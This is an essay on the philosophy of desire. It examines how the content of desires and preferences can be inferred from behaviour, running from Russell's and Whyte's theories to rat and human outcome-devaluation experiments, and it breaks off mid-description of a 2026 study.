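# Inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour: the problem of assigning content to desires and preferences

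## What is the content of a desire, and when is a desire fulfilled?

A desire is a state of mind in which someone wants something, such as a drink of water, news of an old friend or the end of a war. People constantly attribute desires to one another, and to dogs and babies, mostly from what they see them do. Philosophers of mind ask which facts about a creature make it true that it wants one thing rather than another. Economists and decision theorists face a version of this question when they infer preferences from choices, as do machine-learning researchers who write algorithms to estimate what people value from their behaviour. The problem is much the same in each field, because an act comes from a desire together with some beliefs, and an observer who is free to adjust the beliefs can fit many different desires to the same act.

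*Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler 2006) gives the example of a person who wants chocolate, goes to the fridge and gets some. Call her Joan, and suppose an observer sees only her walk to the fridge and the chocolate in her hand. Several combinations of desire and belief would explain her trip equally well. The most obvious is that she wanted chocolate and believed there was some in the fridge. But she may have wanted something sweet and believed the chocolate was the only sweet thing there. She may have wanted to empty the fridge and believed the chocolate was the last item in it, or wanted to please a guest and believed the guest liked chocolate. If the observer also allows for mistakes, Joan may have wanted cheese and thought the packet was cheese.

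### Content and fulfilment conditions

The content of a mental state is what the state is about. A belief's content gives its truth condition, the state of affairs that makes it true. A desire's content gives its fulfilment condition, the state of affairs that fulfils it. If Joan wants chocolate, getting chocolate fulfils her desire. But if she gets the chocolate because she wants to please her guest, that desire isn't fulfilled until the guest is pleased.

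Everyday speech often names only the object of a desire ("Joan wants chocolate") and leaves the state of affairs to be guessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She might have a cup soon without drinking it, have one someday without drinking it, drink one soon, or drink one someday. There seems to be a fact about which of these would give her what she wants, presumably drinking a cup soon. Most theorists conclude that desires are for states of affairs, which can be spelled out in a clause beginning with "that". Some maintain that there are desires simply for objects, partly because animals seem to have desires without being able to grasp propositions. The usual reply is that the same point applies to an owl hunting a vole, since some outcomes involving the vole would give the owl what it wants and others would not. That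 reply seems right, and it requires only this division of outcomes, not that the owl entertain anything like a sentence.

A fulfilment condition is loose in one way and strict in another. It is loose because many particular situations meet it. Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, notes that someone who wants a ham sandwich can get what she wants with the radio on or off, in sunshine or not, so that the condition is really a set of more specific ones. It is strict because two descriptions of the very same object can give different contents. Stephane may want a piece of the cake on the left without wanting a piece of the last Linzer torte that the chef made yesterday, even if the cake on the left is that torte. Baumann's grimmer example is a man who drinks hemlock. To report that he wanted to drink what was in the cup leaves open whether he wanted to die or to quench his thirst.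 So even a complete record of the objects an agent goes for would leave the content of the agent's desires unsettled. (Ordinary reports of desires also leave out conditions that matter, such as that the chocolate not be mouldy.)

Beliefs and desires can share a content. Joan can believe that there is chocolate in the fridge, and she can also want there to be. The two attitudes differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. Beliefs should fit the world, whereas desires call for the world to fit them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* puts the standard view, a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and a desire is fulfilled if the world comes to be as the agent wants it. If the fridge is empty, Joan's belief is false and she should give it up. Her desire is unfulfilled but not mistaken, and she can fulfil it by buying chocolate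 and putting it in the fridge.

Comparing beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to imperative ones helps up to a point, but there is little sign of agreement on what the comparison literally means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On one reading, a belief ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to a desire. On another, the difference is causal, in that the world tends to produce true beliefs and desires tend to produce a world that fulfils them. Anyone hoping to explain content in scientific terms will prefer the causal reading, because the first relies on an unexplained "ought", which is hardly easier to find in the brain than content is.

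### Fulfilment and felt satisfaction

Getting what one wants usually feels good or brings relief, but the feeling does not determine whether the desire was fulfilled. In Baumann's example, Annie is hungry and wants a ham sandwich. She eats one and is as hungry as before, perhaps hungrier, and may even regret the choice. Her desire was still fulfilled, because she wanted a ham sandwich and got one. If she had been given a cheese sandwich instead, her desire would not have been fulfilled, even if the cheese had left her more contented than the ham.

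Felt satisfaction and fulfilment can each occur without the other because they are different sorts of thing. Felt satisfaction is an event in the agent, whereas fulfilment is a match between the content of the desire and how the world turns out, which the agent may not know about. If Joan wants to please her guest, her desire is fulfilled when the guest eats the chocolate with delight, even if she is asleep at the time. Some desires can only be fulfilled without felt satisfaction. Chandler mentions the desire to be cremated and the desire that one's distant descendants prosper, both of which are fulfilled after the agent has died.

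Many writers use "satisfied" for fulfilment, for contentment, or for whatever brings a desire to an end, which makes the three easy to confuse. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, argues that there are several distinct concepts of satisfaction here, and points out that philosophers have used intuitive judgments about satisfaction as data for theories of what desires are and what they are for. If Shaw is right, those judgments need to be sorted by concept before they can support a theory. The judgment that Annie was satisfied by the cheese sandwich is about how she felt, and a theory of content would be mistaken to treat it as a fact about what she wanted. Bertrand Russell, however, tied the content of a desire to what brings the wanting to an end, and Ludwig Wittgenstein attacked that kind of view.

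### Preferences need content too

Economists mostly speak of preferences rather than desires, which might seem to avoid the question of content. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, distinguishes the two by saying that preferences rank alternatives and wants do not. Joan may want chocolate and also want to stay in her chair. Those wants do not settle what she will do, but her preference between them does, given what she believes about her options.

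Decision theorists and economists commonly assume that preference is more basic than desire and that desire reduces to it. Fanciullo (2025), in *Preference as Desire*, argues that this view has unacceptable psychological implications and reverses the order, so that to prefer chocolate to honey is to desire chocolate more than honey. This dispute matters little for the problem of content, because preferences are between things under some description, and the description matters as much as it does for desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the case of a person offered a batch of wood or a crate of bricks. Her preference depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture, because she is ranking the results she could get with the goods.

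Hausman takes the same point further by arguing that whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether he has had a large dinner, whether he is on a diet, and whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his suit. The standard axioms of economic theory require an agent's ranking to be complete, consistent and unaffected by context. Hausman argues that the alternatives must be entire states of the world that differ only in the number of scoops if Jack's preferences are to meet these axioms. He grants that this is an idealisation, but it still implies that "Jack prefers two scoops" is an abbreviation, like "Joan wants chocolate".

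What an agent's preferences lead her to choose also depends on her beliefs. She may prefer one option but choose another because she falsely believes that the first is unavailable. Joan might like ice cream better than chocolate but take the chocolate because she thinks the freezer is empty. Hausman concludes that nobody can infer preferences from choices, or choices from preferences, without information about beliefs. This conclusion is hard to reject. A theorist could avoid it by defining "prefers" as "chooses", but then the preference would no longer explain the choice, and the account would leave out Joan's liking for ice cream.

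### What a naturalistic account has to do

*Problems of representation II* (Ryder, 2009) describes naturalising content as saying which natural, scientifically accessible facts give a mental state its content, and why. For desires, this means completing a sentence of the form "a state of an agent is a desire for chocolate if and only if …" without using "about", "true", "fulfilled" or any other word that takes content for granted.

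The problem of content arises from the thought that mental states are, or depend on, physical states of the brain. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, asks how an arrangement of neurons could be about Lima, a city the person has never seen. Functionalism, the theory that mental states are internal causes linking perception to behaviour, does not answer this by itself, because it describes causes inside the head without explaining why any of them should be about something outside it.

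The causal story cannot be repaired by saying that a desire is for whatever it brings about, because a desire brings about many things. Joan's desire sends her to the fridge, and as a result she has chocolate, the fridge is slightly warmer, and the rustling of the wrapper has woken the baby. Papineau points out that, on this proposal, the object of a desire could be any of its unintended consequences as well as the thing the agent wanted. An account of content must therefore identify which of a desire's effects the desire is for.

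A theory of the content of desires must also leave room for things to go wrong. For beliefs, this means that misrepresentation must be possible. *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* illustrates this with a bee's dance that indicates nectar 250 metres away in the direction of the sun. A theory must explain how the dance can be incorrect when no nectar is there. A desire cannot be false, but the acts it causes can fail. If Joan wants chocolate and comes back with an empty wrapper, her desire was still for chocolate, so its content cannot be whatever it happened to produce on that occasion. Some desires never produce their objects. People seem able to wish that they had never been born, or that pi were a rational number. Calling these extreme cases mere wishes, rather than desires in the full sense, is defensible. It is much less attractive to say the same of the desire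 that one's descendants prosper, which can move a person to save money for decades.

It can also be hard to determine how specific a desire's content is. Ryder discusses the same difficulty for signals. A signal that carries the information that a tuba is present also carries the information that a brass instrument is present, though the perceiver may not know what a brass instrument is. Similarly, whenever Joan gets sweet chocolate she also gets something sweet, so we cannot tell which she wanted just from the occasions on which she got chocolate.

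Theorists who try to meet these demands often end up assuming what they set out to explain. A natural way to allow for error is to say that a state's content is fixed by what happens in good conditions, but one has to know what the state represents to say which conditions are good. Ryder notes that recognising tubas may take good light, while recognising stars takes darkness. The same circularity arises if a desire is said to be for what it brings about when all goes well, because "well" turns out to mean that the agent gets what she wants.

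A last constraint is that a theory should not imply that people are usually and radically wrong about what they and others believe and want, unless it convincingly explains so large an error. Without this constraint, Ryder observes, one could just as well propose that every mental state has the content that Bozo is a clown. Ryder adds that critics have had strong reasons for accusing every existing theory of violating it.

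### Why start from behaviour

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and the most widely held theories of desire develop that remark. An observer can also ask an adult what they want, but the answer is evidence only if its words have meaning, and meaning is itself a form of content. Owls, rats and infants cannot answer. They are also a problem for the theory that to desire something is to judge it good, because rats apparently want to get away from cats, and it is doubtful that they have any notion of goodness. An observer can still watch how they move, and can describe where a rat runs and what happens next without mentioning what the rat wants.

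Behaviour could be excellent evidence of desire even if desire doesn't consist in behaviour. Galen Strawson has argued that we can conceive of creatures that are disposed to feel pleasure and displeasure but not to act, and that these creatures would still seem to have desires. For the agents whose desires people try to work out, though, behaviour is usually the best evidence.

The simplest definition is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This suits a naturalist because it mentions no beliefs, but it implies that a woman with a tendency to stutter desires to stutter. The usual improvement is that an agent who desires something is disposed to do whatever she *believes* is likely to bring it about. This avoids the problem with the stutter, but not every counterexample. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way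 will produce a double fault, and whose nerves make him serve in exactly that way. The definition wrongly implies that he wants to double-fault. It also relies on the agent's beliefs, and we still have to explain where their content comes from.

More observation helps less than one might expect. Suppose the observer removes the chocolate from the fridge and leaves a jar of honey. Joan opens the door, looks in, and takes nothing. This doesn't rule out the hypothesis that she only wanted something sweet, because she may have believed the honey belonged to her guest.

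## Is the thing wanted whatever ends the wanting and rewards the act?

Joan walks to the fridge, takes out the chocolate, eats it and sits down again. If her desire were for whatever ended this sequence, an observer could work out what she wanted from her movements, without knowing what she believed. Bertrand Russell proposed a theory of this kind in 1921. J. T. Whyte's account of basic desires, published seventy years later, is best understood as an attempt to repair it.

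### Russell's behaviour cycle

On the ordinary view, as Russell described it, a desire is an attitude towards something imagined. Najjar, in *Russell's criticisms of "the common-sense view of desire"*, identifies the two kinds of evidence that Russell brought against this view. The first is psychoanalysts' reports that people act for purposes they don't know they have. The second is that we call an animal hungry or inquisitive because of what it does, without needing to suppose that it foresees anything. Russell admitted that such facts do not refute the ordinary view, but they gave him a reason to look for a definition of desire that would fit both dogs and people, and would not require either to have an accurate idea of what they wanted.

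In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell bases his definition of desire on the "behaviour-cycle", a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it. The cycle's "purpose" is the result that ends it, normally with a period of rest. The animal desires that result for as long as the cycle lasts. Russell also defines feelings by what they do. "Discomfort" is the property a sensation, image or other mental occurrence has of starting a cycle, and "pleasure" is the property of the mental occurrences in which the cycle ends. A hungry animal is restless until it eats, and its hunger is a desire for food because food brings it to rest.

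This account is attractive partly because it explains why some desires are more specific than others. Any food will end ordinary hunger, but the sight of a particular cake may start a cycle that only that cake will end. The account also allows for unconscious desires, because a desire is conscious, in Russell's sense, only if the agent has a true belief about what will bring quiescence. Baumann points out that, on this account, we learn our own desires as we learn other people's, by watching what we do and what settles us. Suppose Joan thinks she wants chocolate, eats some, stays restless, and calms down only when her guest comes in to talk. Russell's theory implies that she wanted company, and most people can remember being wrong about themselves in a similar way.

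### The punch in the stomach

Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if I wanted to eat an apple, and someone punched me in the stomach so that I lost my appetite, then on this theory the punch was what I wanted. He also complained that Russell's use of "wish" makes nonsense of saying "I wished for an apple, but a pear has satisfied me", which people do say and others understand.

Russell had already used much the same argument against William James's theory of knowledge, in a 1913 manuscript that Griffin (2015) discusses in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*. Russell imagines setting out for the next street to look for his dog and falling into a coal-cellar, where the dog has also fallen. He has found the dog, but nobody would say that he had known where it was. Russell thought James could not explain why not without distinguishing intended from unintended consequences. Griffin removes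 the dog from the cellar and applies the example to Russell's later theory of desire. The fall still ends the search, so the theory implies that Russell desired to fall into a coal-cellar.

Russell would presumably have replied that the fall and the punch are accidents, which his definition excludes. He defined an accident as the intervention of purely physical laws causing mechanical movements. But gravity and the mechanics of levers act on a walking animal as well as on a falling one, and a bungee jumper who jumps on purpose drops just as a corpse would. In Griffin's simplest example, a bottle slips from his fingers and smashes. It would have fallen the same way if he had let go deliberately. We call it an accident because we know that he wanted a drink, but the theory was supposed to provide that kind of knowledge.

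The exception for new cycles is worse. Anthony Kenny argued in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963) that it makes the definition unusable because it leads to a regress. To find a cycle's purpose, we have to see where such cycles end when nothing interrupts them. To recognise an interruption by another cycle, we must identify that other cycle, which means knowing where *it* ends when nothing interrupts it, and so on. Griffin thinks Kenny slightly overstates the problem, since we need only notice that a new cycle has begun, not which one it is. But behaviour often doesn't reveal even that. A man who goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none, and eats an apple looks exactly like a man who wanted an apple all along. And if someone sets out every day to do 75 push-ups but gives up in pain at 50, Russell's theory implies that 50 was the aim each time.

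Russell might appeal to the word "tends" and say that a desire is for the result that cycles of its kind usually end in. Looking for apples does not tend to end in a punch. Griffin objects that this assumes we already know which cycles are of the apple-seeking kind. To work out how often a class of behaviour ends in an apple, we must first choose the class, and Russell cannot choose it by asking what the agents were looking for. Even with a suitable class, the proposal can't make sense of people who are bad at what they do. It implies that a police force that rarely catches criminals wants them to escape. Attempts to build a perpetual motion machine have all failed, so no choice of class could show that the inventors wanted a working machine.

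Baumann thinks part of the theory can be saved. The punch ends the desire but does not satisfy it, because satisfaction involves pleasure or relief. Russell can require that the desire end pleasantly, and that the pleasure come from behaviour the discomfort caused. This excludes the punch, and also some pleasant endings that have nothing to do with the agent's efforts, such as a falling branch that happens to scratch an itchy elbow, or a drug secretly put in the agent's coffee to make them happy.

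This answers the punch example but not the pear example. The person who ate the pear was pleased through her own efforts, but the pear was still not what she had wished for. Baumann agrees with Wittgenstein here. The relation between a desire and its fulfilment condition is internal, meaning that to say which desire someone has is already to say what would fulfil it, whether or not anything ever does. Baumann keeps part of Russell's view, as a connection between beliefs. "I want to eat an apple, but that won't satisfy me in any way" sounds paradoxical. A rational person who believes she wants something will also believe that getting it would be satisfying to some degree. An addict who desires his drug but thinks it would, all things considered, do nothing for him is to that extent irrational.

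That connection seems plausible for a desire for apples, but less so for the desire to be cremated, unless "satisfying" is stretched to mean only "worth choosing". In any case, it doesn't help to derive the content of desires from what satisfies them, because it connects beliefs about desires whose content is already given.

### Salted peanuts and sour grapes

A theory of desire needs more than a way of excluding outside interference like the punch. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, gives two cases with no such interference. Someone who eats a salted peanut gets what she wanted and then wants peanuts more than before. Someone who cannot reach some grapes may decide that they are sour and stop wanting them. So a desire can persist after it is fulfilled, or end because it was not fulfilled.

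Whyte answered a milder version of the peanut case, in which someone drinks a cup of tea and then wants another. As *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad 2017) reports, Whyte denies that the original desire survives its fulfilment. Either a new desire for a second cup has replaced it, or there were two desires from the start. This is reasonable for tea but harder to apply to peanuts, because the craving may not let up at all between one nut and the next, which leaves it unclear whether a single state has persisted or a second has replaced the first. Whyte can't argue that there must be two because one was for the first peanut and the other for the second, since that counts desires by their content. Whyte needs an independent way of counting them, perhaps by looking at what happens in the brain, but it is not obvious that this would reveal two separate desires.

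The sour grapes case is a more serious difficulty for a theory based only on what ends a desire, and Baumann's repair does not resolve it. The fox in the fable jumps because it wants the grapes, fails, decides that they are not worth having, and may well feel better as a result. Its desire has ended in relief, and behaviour that the desire caused brought about that relief. In Chandler's bleaker example, a lifetime of failure puts an end to a strong ambition. But the fox's relief does not make it any keener to jump at that vine the next time it wants grapes.

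### Adding reinforcement

Russell considered an animal that falls over a cliff. It moves restlessly until it reaches the ground and then lies still, which looks like a behaviour cycle whose purpose was to hit the ground. One of his replies was that an animal which survives a fall tends not to repeat it. Griffin shows that repetition is too crude a test of desire. A stunned animal may struggle to its feet and fall again several times without wanting to. A mountaineer who wanted to be the first to climb a peak cannot do it twice, and a castaway driven by hunger to eat his companion is unlikely to do such a thing again. Still, Russell's reply comes close to the idea that getting what one wants encourages one to act in the same way again, which is the basis of a different family of theories.

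Fred Dretske developed this view in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and Ludwig (1993) summarises the part about desire in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*. A creature has an internal state that indicates some condition around it, and while that condition holds, it makes a movement that results in R. The creature may have a tendency for such results to bring the internal state to cause the movement. Dretske calls this tendency a pure desire for R. For example, if a rat presses a lever while a light is on and receives water, the sight of the light may afterwards make it press. The rat's desire for water is the tendency through which water had that effect.

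Dretske did not offer this as a complete theory of desire, but Timothy Schroeder later did. In his version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Because this definition already relies on representations, it cannot by itself explain where the content of desires comes from. It also allows a creature that could neither move nor feel to have desires, provided it learned in the right way, which strikes many people as outlandish.

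Ludwig makes two criticisms of Dretske's account of belief that bear on any theory based on reinforcement, and he holds that similar criticisms apply to Dretske's account of desire. First, if you became convinced that a man had come into existence five minutes ago, you would still explain what he did by citing his reasons, although he would have almost no history of learning. Second, the same belief can lead to very different behaviour. The belief that you have insulted me may make me hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else I think and want. Joan's desire for chocolate can likewise send her to the fridge, a shop or the telephone, and it is hard to see how a link between one inner state and one movement could account for all of these.

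Whyte's paper "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991) combines Russell's idea with Dretske's. An outcome fulfils a basic desire if it would end the desire in a way that makes the agent more likely to repeat the act when the same desire returns. The reinforcement requirement excludes the punch and the sour grapes, which end the desire without encouraging the agent to repeat the act. The requirement that the desire end excludes encouraging signs along the way. The sight of a familiar wrapper may strengthen Joan's habit of opening the fridge, but she still wants the chocolate.

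Shojaeenejad explains that Whyte requires only that reinforcement would take place if the outcome came about, even if none ever has. The man who is five minutes old can therefore want chocolate, and so can someone who will never get any. This answers Ludwig's point about history, but not the point about plasticity. Whyte needed basic desires not to depend on beliefs, because he hoped to derive the truth conditions of beliefs from the contents of a few basic desires, and the contents of all other desires from those truth conditions.

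Whyte did not state the condition formally. Chandler reconstructs it along these lines, where G is an outcome and D a desire. G fulfils D if and only if:

(i) D leads the agent to perform some act A, A brings about G, and G puts an end to D; and

(ii) the ending of D makes it more probable that D will cause A in future.

In Joan's case, D is her desire and A is her trip to the fridge. Because D must lead to A and A must bring about G, the outcome has to result from a trip she made because of the desire, which rules out whatever happens to her by chance. The requirement that G end D is Russell's idea. Of everything the trip causes, including a slightly warmer fridge and a baby woken by the wrapper, only getting chocolate stops the wanting. Clause (ii) is Dretske's idea, and it holds if she is now more likely to go to the fridge when she next wants the same thing.

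Wittgenstein's punch fails this test in one of two ways. If a stranger walks in and hits her, the blow did not result from anything her desire made her do, so (i) is false. If she went to an orchard for an apple and the farmer hit her there, the blow resulted from her desire and ended it, so (i) is true. But being hit does not make her more likely to go to that orchard the next time she wants an apple, so (ii) is false. In Chandler's own example, a hungry person drinks a glass of sour milk because of the desire for food, and the milk ends that desire. But nobody is more inclined to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry, so (ii) is false here too.

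Taken literally, the formal version is narrower than Whyte's idea, because it mentions an act that D actually causes. Adding "would" in the right places fixes this. A harder problem is that several outcomes can pass the test at once. Joan's trip puts chocolate in her hand, then in her mouth, then sugar in her blood. Each of these leads to the next and all of them lead to the end of her desire, so (i) is true of each. If (ii) holds, it holds whichever of them we call G, so Chandler's definition does not determine which one she wanted.

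### Two problems with cherries

Whyte saw that the condition, as it stands, gives the wrong result in both directions. An outcome can fulfil a desire without ending it or reinforcing any act. Suppose Joan wants to have some cherries, and while she is talking to a friend at the market, the friend slips a bag of them into her handbag without her noticing. Her desire is fulfilled, because she has cherries, but it does not end, and she goes on looking along the stalls. Nothing she did, such as stopping to talk to the friend, becomes more likely to be repeated.

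Suppose Joan wants to eat real cherries, not imitations, because she believes real ones are healthier. A man sells her imitations that he says are genuine, and she cannot taste the difference. Eating them ends her desire, and the next time she wants cherries she goes back to the same stall. The imitations pass Whyte's test, although they are not what she wanted. At best, the test suggests that she wanted either real cherries or imitations. Shojaeenejad gives a parallel case. A man sends his savings to a fraudulent investment service, sees the figures on his screen go up, and sends more. The rising figures ease his desire for more wealth, at least for a time, and reinforce what he did, even though he is getting poorer.

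The theory gets these cases wrong for the same reason. An outcome can end a desire and reinforce an act only by affecting the agent, and it usually does so through her senses. But she may want something that her senses can miss or mistake. An infant might want only something that tastes like a cherry. Joan seems to have wanted more than that, because she would be annoyed to hear that the stallholder had cheated her, and it would be strange for a theory of content to imply that she had nothing to be annoyed about.

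### Normal conditions

Whyte's solution is that the content of a basic desire is whatever would end it and reinforce the act in normal conditions. Conditions are not normal when someone fails to notice the cherries in her own handbag or cannot tell a cherry from a fake. This account needs a definition of "normal", and Whyte rejected two. The first defines normal conditions as those in which a basic desire ends with reinforcement just when it is fulfilled, which is circular. The second defines them as the conditions that usually hold, but error can be typical. If imitations drove nearly all the real cherries off the market, Joan would still want real ones, even though she would be fooled most of the time.

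Whyte proposes that an outcome fulfils a basic desire if it would end the desire and reinforce the act, and would still do so however much the agent's perception improved. If Joan's palate were good enough, real cherries would still satisfy her but the imitations would not, so the imitations were never what she wanted. The handbag case needs a slightly different reading, because the cherries there had no effect that could survive such an improvement. We have to consider instead the effect they would have if her senses were sharp enough for her to notice them.

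Shojaeenejad objects that better perception does not help in every case where a desire is fulfilled without reinforcement. Suppose Joan is paralysed, and some outside force puts a cherry into her mouth and works her jaws and throat until she has swallowed it. She has eaten a cherry, but however good her perception, she did nothing that could be reinforced. The objection seems less damaging than it looks, because Whyte can say that eating the cherry would have reinforced any act of hers that had brought it about, and his theory already relies on claims about what would happen.

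Anandi Hattiangadi (2007) raised a more serious objection. She argued that we can't decide what counts as an improvement in someone's perception without assuming something about what that person wants, which makes the account circular again. Shojaeenejad considers the obvious reply that an improvement could simply be an increase in the number of states of the world the agent can tell apart. For example, we can say whether someone's palate has become more discriminating without knowing what they want to eat.

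Shojaeenejad answers that most such increases have nothing to do with cherries. What Joan would do if she could perceive microscopic events does not seem relevant to what she wants from the fruit stall. The relevant improvement is the ability to tell cherries from imitations, and we can identify that ability only if we already know that she wants cherries. Whyte might respond that he does not need to identify it, because his condition covers every improvement and the irrelevant ones would not change how she reacts to cherries.

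But a Joan who could see everything that lives on the skin of a cherry might never want one again. Or suppose the change is less drastic. Joan is now happy with cherries of widely varying acidity, but after her palate improves, only cherries of one particular acidity will satisfy her. By Whyte's test, these must be what she wanted all along. It is more natural to say that she used to want cherries and has since become fussy. As Shojaeenejad says, the outcome no longer satisfies her because the improvement changed what she desires.

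With both the imitations and the acidity, something that used to satisfy Joan stops satisfying her when her perception improves. We want to say that the improvement revealed what she had wanted in the case of the imitations, but gave her a new desire in the case of the acidity. The only available difference seems to be that her original desire was for real cherries but not for cherries of that acidity, which is what the test was supposed to tell us. So I think Hattiangadi was right that Whyte's proposal is circular, but the circularity comes from having to separate the improvements that reveal a desire from those that alter it, rather than from the word "improvement".

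Even if Joan's palate became good enough to tell the two fruits apart, she might not care about the difference. She can't learn from the tastes alone which fruit is real, and she may even like the imitation better. It will stop satisfying her only if she comes to believe that this is how an imitation tastes. Whether an outcome ends her desire therefore depends on what she believes about it, but basic desires were supposed to be the ones whose content could be fixed without mentioning beliefs. Shojaeenejad's remedy is to start with more basic desires, those for one's own sensations, such as a cherry-like taste.

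### The corner shop

Papineau has a different objection to reinforcement, which would stand even if someone found a good definition of normal conditions. Suppose an act regularly leads to a result that a creature wants. The creature can come to want the act for its own sake, which is how Papineau understands reinforcement. Or it can notice that the act leads to the result, and choose the act for that reason whenever it wants the result. Papineau regards the first as evolutionarily more primitive. Humans can do the second, so automatic reinforcement would be unnecessary for them and might do harm, and it would be surprising if every success brought it about. Papineau reports that it doesn't, since he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop without ever coming to want to go there for its own sake.

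As it stands, this does not count against Whyte's condition, which requires only that the agent be more likely to repeat the act when the same desire returns. Someone who has found chocolate at the corner shop will probably go back there the next time he wants some, even if he has not grown fond of the shop.

The objection can be revised to meet this reply. When a person who deliberates becomes more likely to repeat an act, it is often because she has learned something, such as that the shop sells chocolate. If she already knew that, her success teaches her nothing. Joan's hundredth visit fulfils her desire as well as her first did, but it need not make another visit more likely. If the owner is putting up a closing-down notice as she pays, her desire is fulfilled and she becomes less likely to go back. Whyte could say that success would reinforce the act if her other beliefs were left out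 of account. But then we would have to know which of her states are beliefs, and how they affect what she does, before we could fix the content of a desire that was meant to be settled before the content of any belief.

Papineau concludes that reinforcement cannot give a general account of desire satisfaction, but Whyte offered it only for basic desires. The objection does not affect a creature that learns by reinforcement alone, although devaluation experiments, which make a reward unattractive after an animal has learned to work for it, raise doubts about how many animals learn this way. The objection is a more serious problem for Whyte's account of human desires. Wanting something to eat was supposed to be a clear case of a basic desire, and Papineau's counterexample is a desire for chocolate. If deliberation can come between success and reinforcement even there, an adult will have few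 basic desires, and Whyte needed enough of them to give content to all her other beliefs and desires.

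## What have animal experiments shown about the goals of learned actions?

After some practice, a hungry rat steadily presses a lever that delivers food pellets. It may want the pellets and have learned that pressing produces them. Or each pellet may merely have strengthened a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the rat now presses whenever it sees the lever, regardless of the result. The food has reinforced pressing in either case, which is awkward for theories like Whyte's and Dretske's that identify what a creature desires partly by what rewards it.

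Psychologists call an animal's lever press a goal-directed action if the animal presses to get the pellet, and a habit if the sight of the lever triggers the press. According to the review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, the animal has a representation of the goal in memory when it performs a goal-directed action, but not when it performs a habit.

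### The outcome-devaluation test

Experimenters find out which kind of pressing they are seeing by changing how much the animal wants the food without giving it any new experience of the lever. They first train a rat to press for a particular food. Then they take the lever away and make the food unattractive, by letting the rat eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride to make it ill, or by letting it eat until it is full. Finally, they return the lever and count the presses, which no longer deliver any food.

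If the rat now presses less than a rat that still likes the food, it must have combined two things it learned separately: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is no longer worth having. It can't have learned by trying that pressing turns out badly, because it has never pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. So what it learned about the lever must have included something about the food. If the pellets had only linked the sight of the lever to a movement, that link would be as strong after the illness as before, and the rat would keep pressing for a food it would refuse to eat.

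The experimenters have to withhold the food in the final stage because getting a nasty pellet after each press could discourage even an animal that presses out of habit. Psychologists call this stage an extinction test because unrewarded pressing gradually fades, which is different from a desire ending.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, first reported the effect using illness to devalue food. To rule out the possibility that illness itself makes rats press less, they gave hungry rats two foods, one earned by pressing a lever and one delivered regardless of what the rats did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated strictly within each session in another. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned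 food pressed less. Later tests, in which pressing produced food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference was not due to a weaker aversion in the free-food group.

Experiments that feed animals before a test need a similar control, because a full animal may do less of everything. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes with a nutritional drink before the test. On one day the drink had the flavour they had earned by pressing, and on another day it had a different flavour. The mice drank similar amounts on both days, but those with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned than after drinking the other one.

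### When the pressing outlasts the desire

Adams found in 1982 that, after longer training, devaluing a reward can stop reducing the action that earned it, and others have since found the same. An overtrained rat may keep pressing a lever that delivered pellets, even though it now avoids the pellets. The effect of the earlier reinforcement persists after the rat has stopped wanting them, so an observer would be wrong to infer that desire from the pressing.

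The reply to Papineau's corner-shop example works here too, because Whyte's condition concerns only what the agent does when the same desire returns. But to use that reply we have to know when the desire is present, and we can't tell that from the rat's pressing alone. The experimenters can tell because they also see whether the rat eats the food.

The amount of training is not a reliable guide to whether an act has become a habit. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, reported the result in their title, and the review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many other studies agree with them. How often the reward comes may matter too. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats trained extensively on two levers, each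 of which delivered its own food. When food became available about every 90 seconds on average, devaluation still reduced the rats' pressing. When it became available about every 15 seconds, devaluation made no difference. (The rats on the faster schedule also received more food in total, so this experiment alone does not separate the rate of reward from its amount.)

### Attempts to produce habits in people

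For a time, one study seemed to show the same change in humans. In Tricomi and colleagues (2009), abstract images signalled when people could earn M&Ms or Fritos by pressing a key. One group trained for a single session and another for six sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the two foods until it lost its appeal. In the final test, people with little training pressed less for the food they had just eaten, while people with more training kept pressing for it.

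Other laboratories could not reproduce this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) described five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining, two of them close copies of Tricomi's experiment. Two further replications, one at several sites and one in a brain scanner as in the original, found that extra training made no difference. In both, however, most people kept pressing for the devalued food whether or not they had received extra training. The researchers concluded that the task created habits so readily that one day of training was enough.

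Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the food. Someone full of M&Ms knows they won't have to eat the ones they earn during the test, and may be happy to take them home. So the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. Fifty-five students trained for two blocks on one day, and 52 for twelve blocks over three days. A message then announced a crisis in which, for example, any further gold would reduce their earnings.

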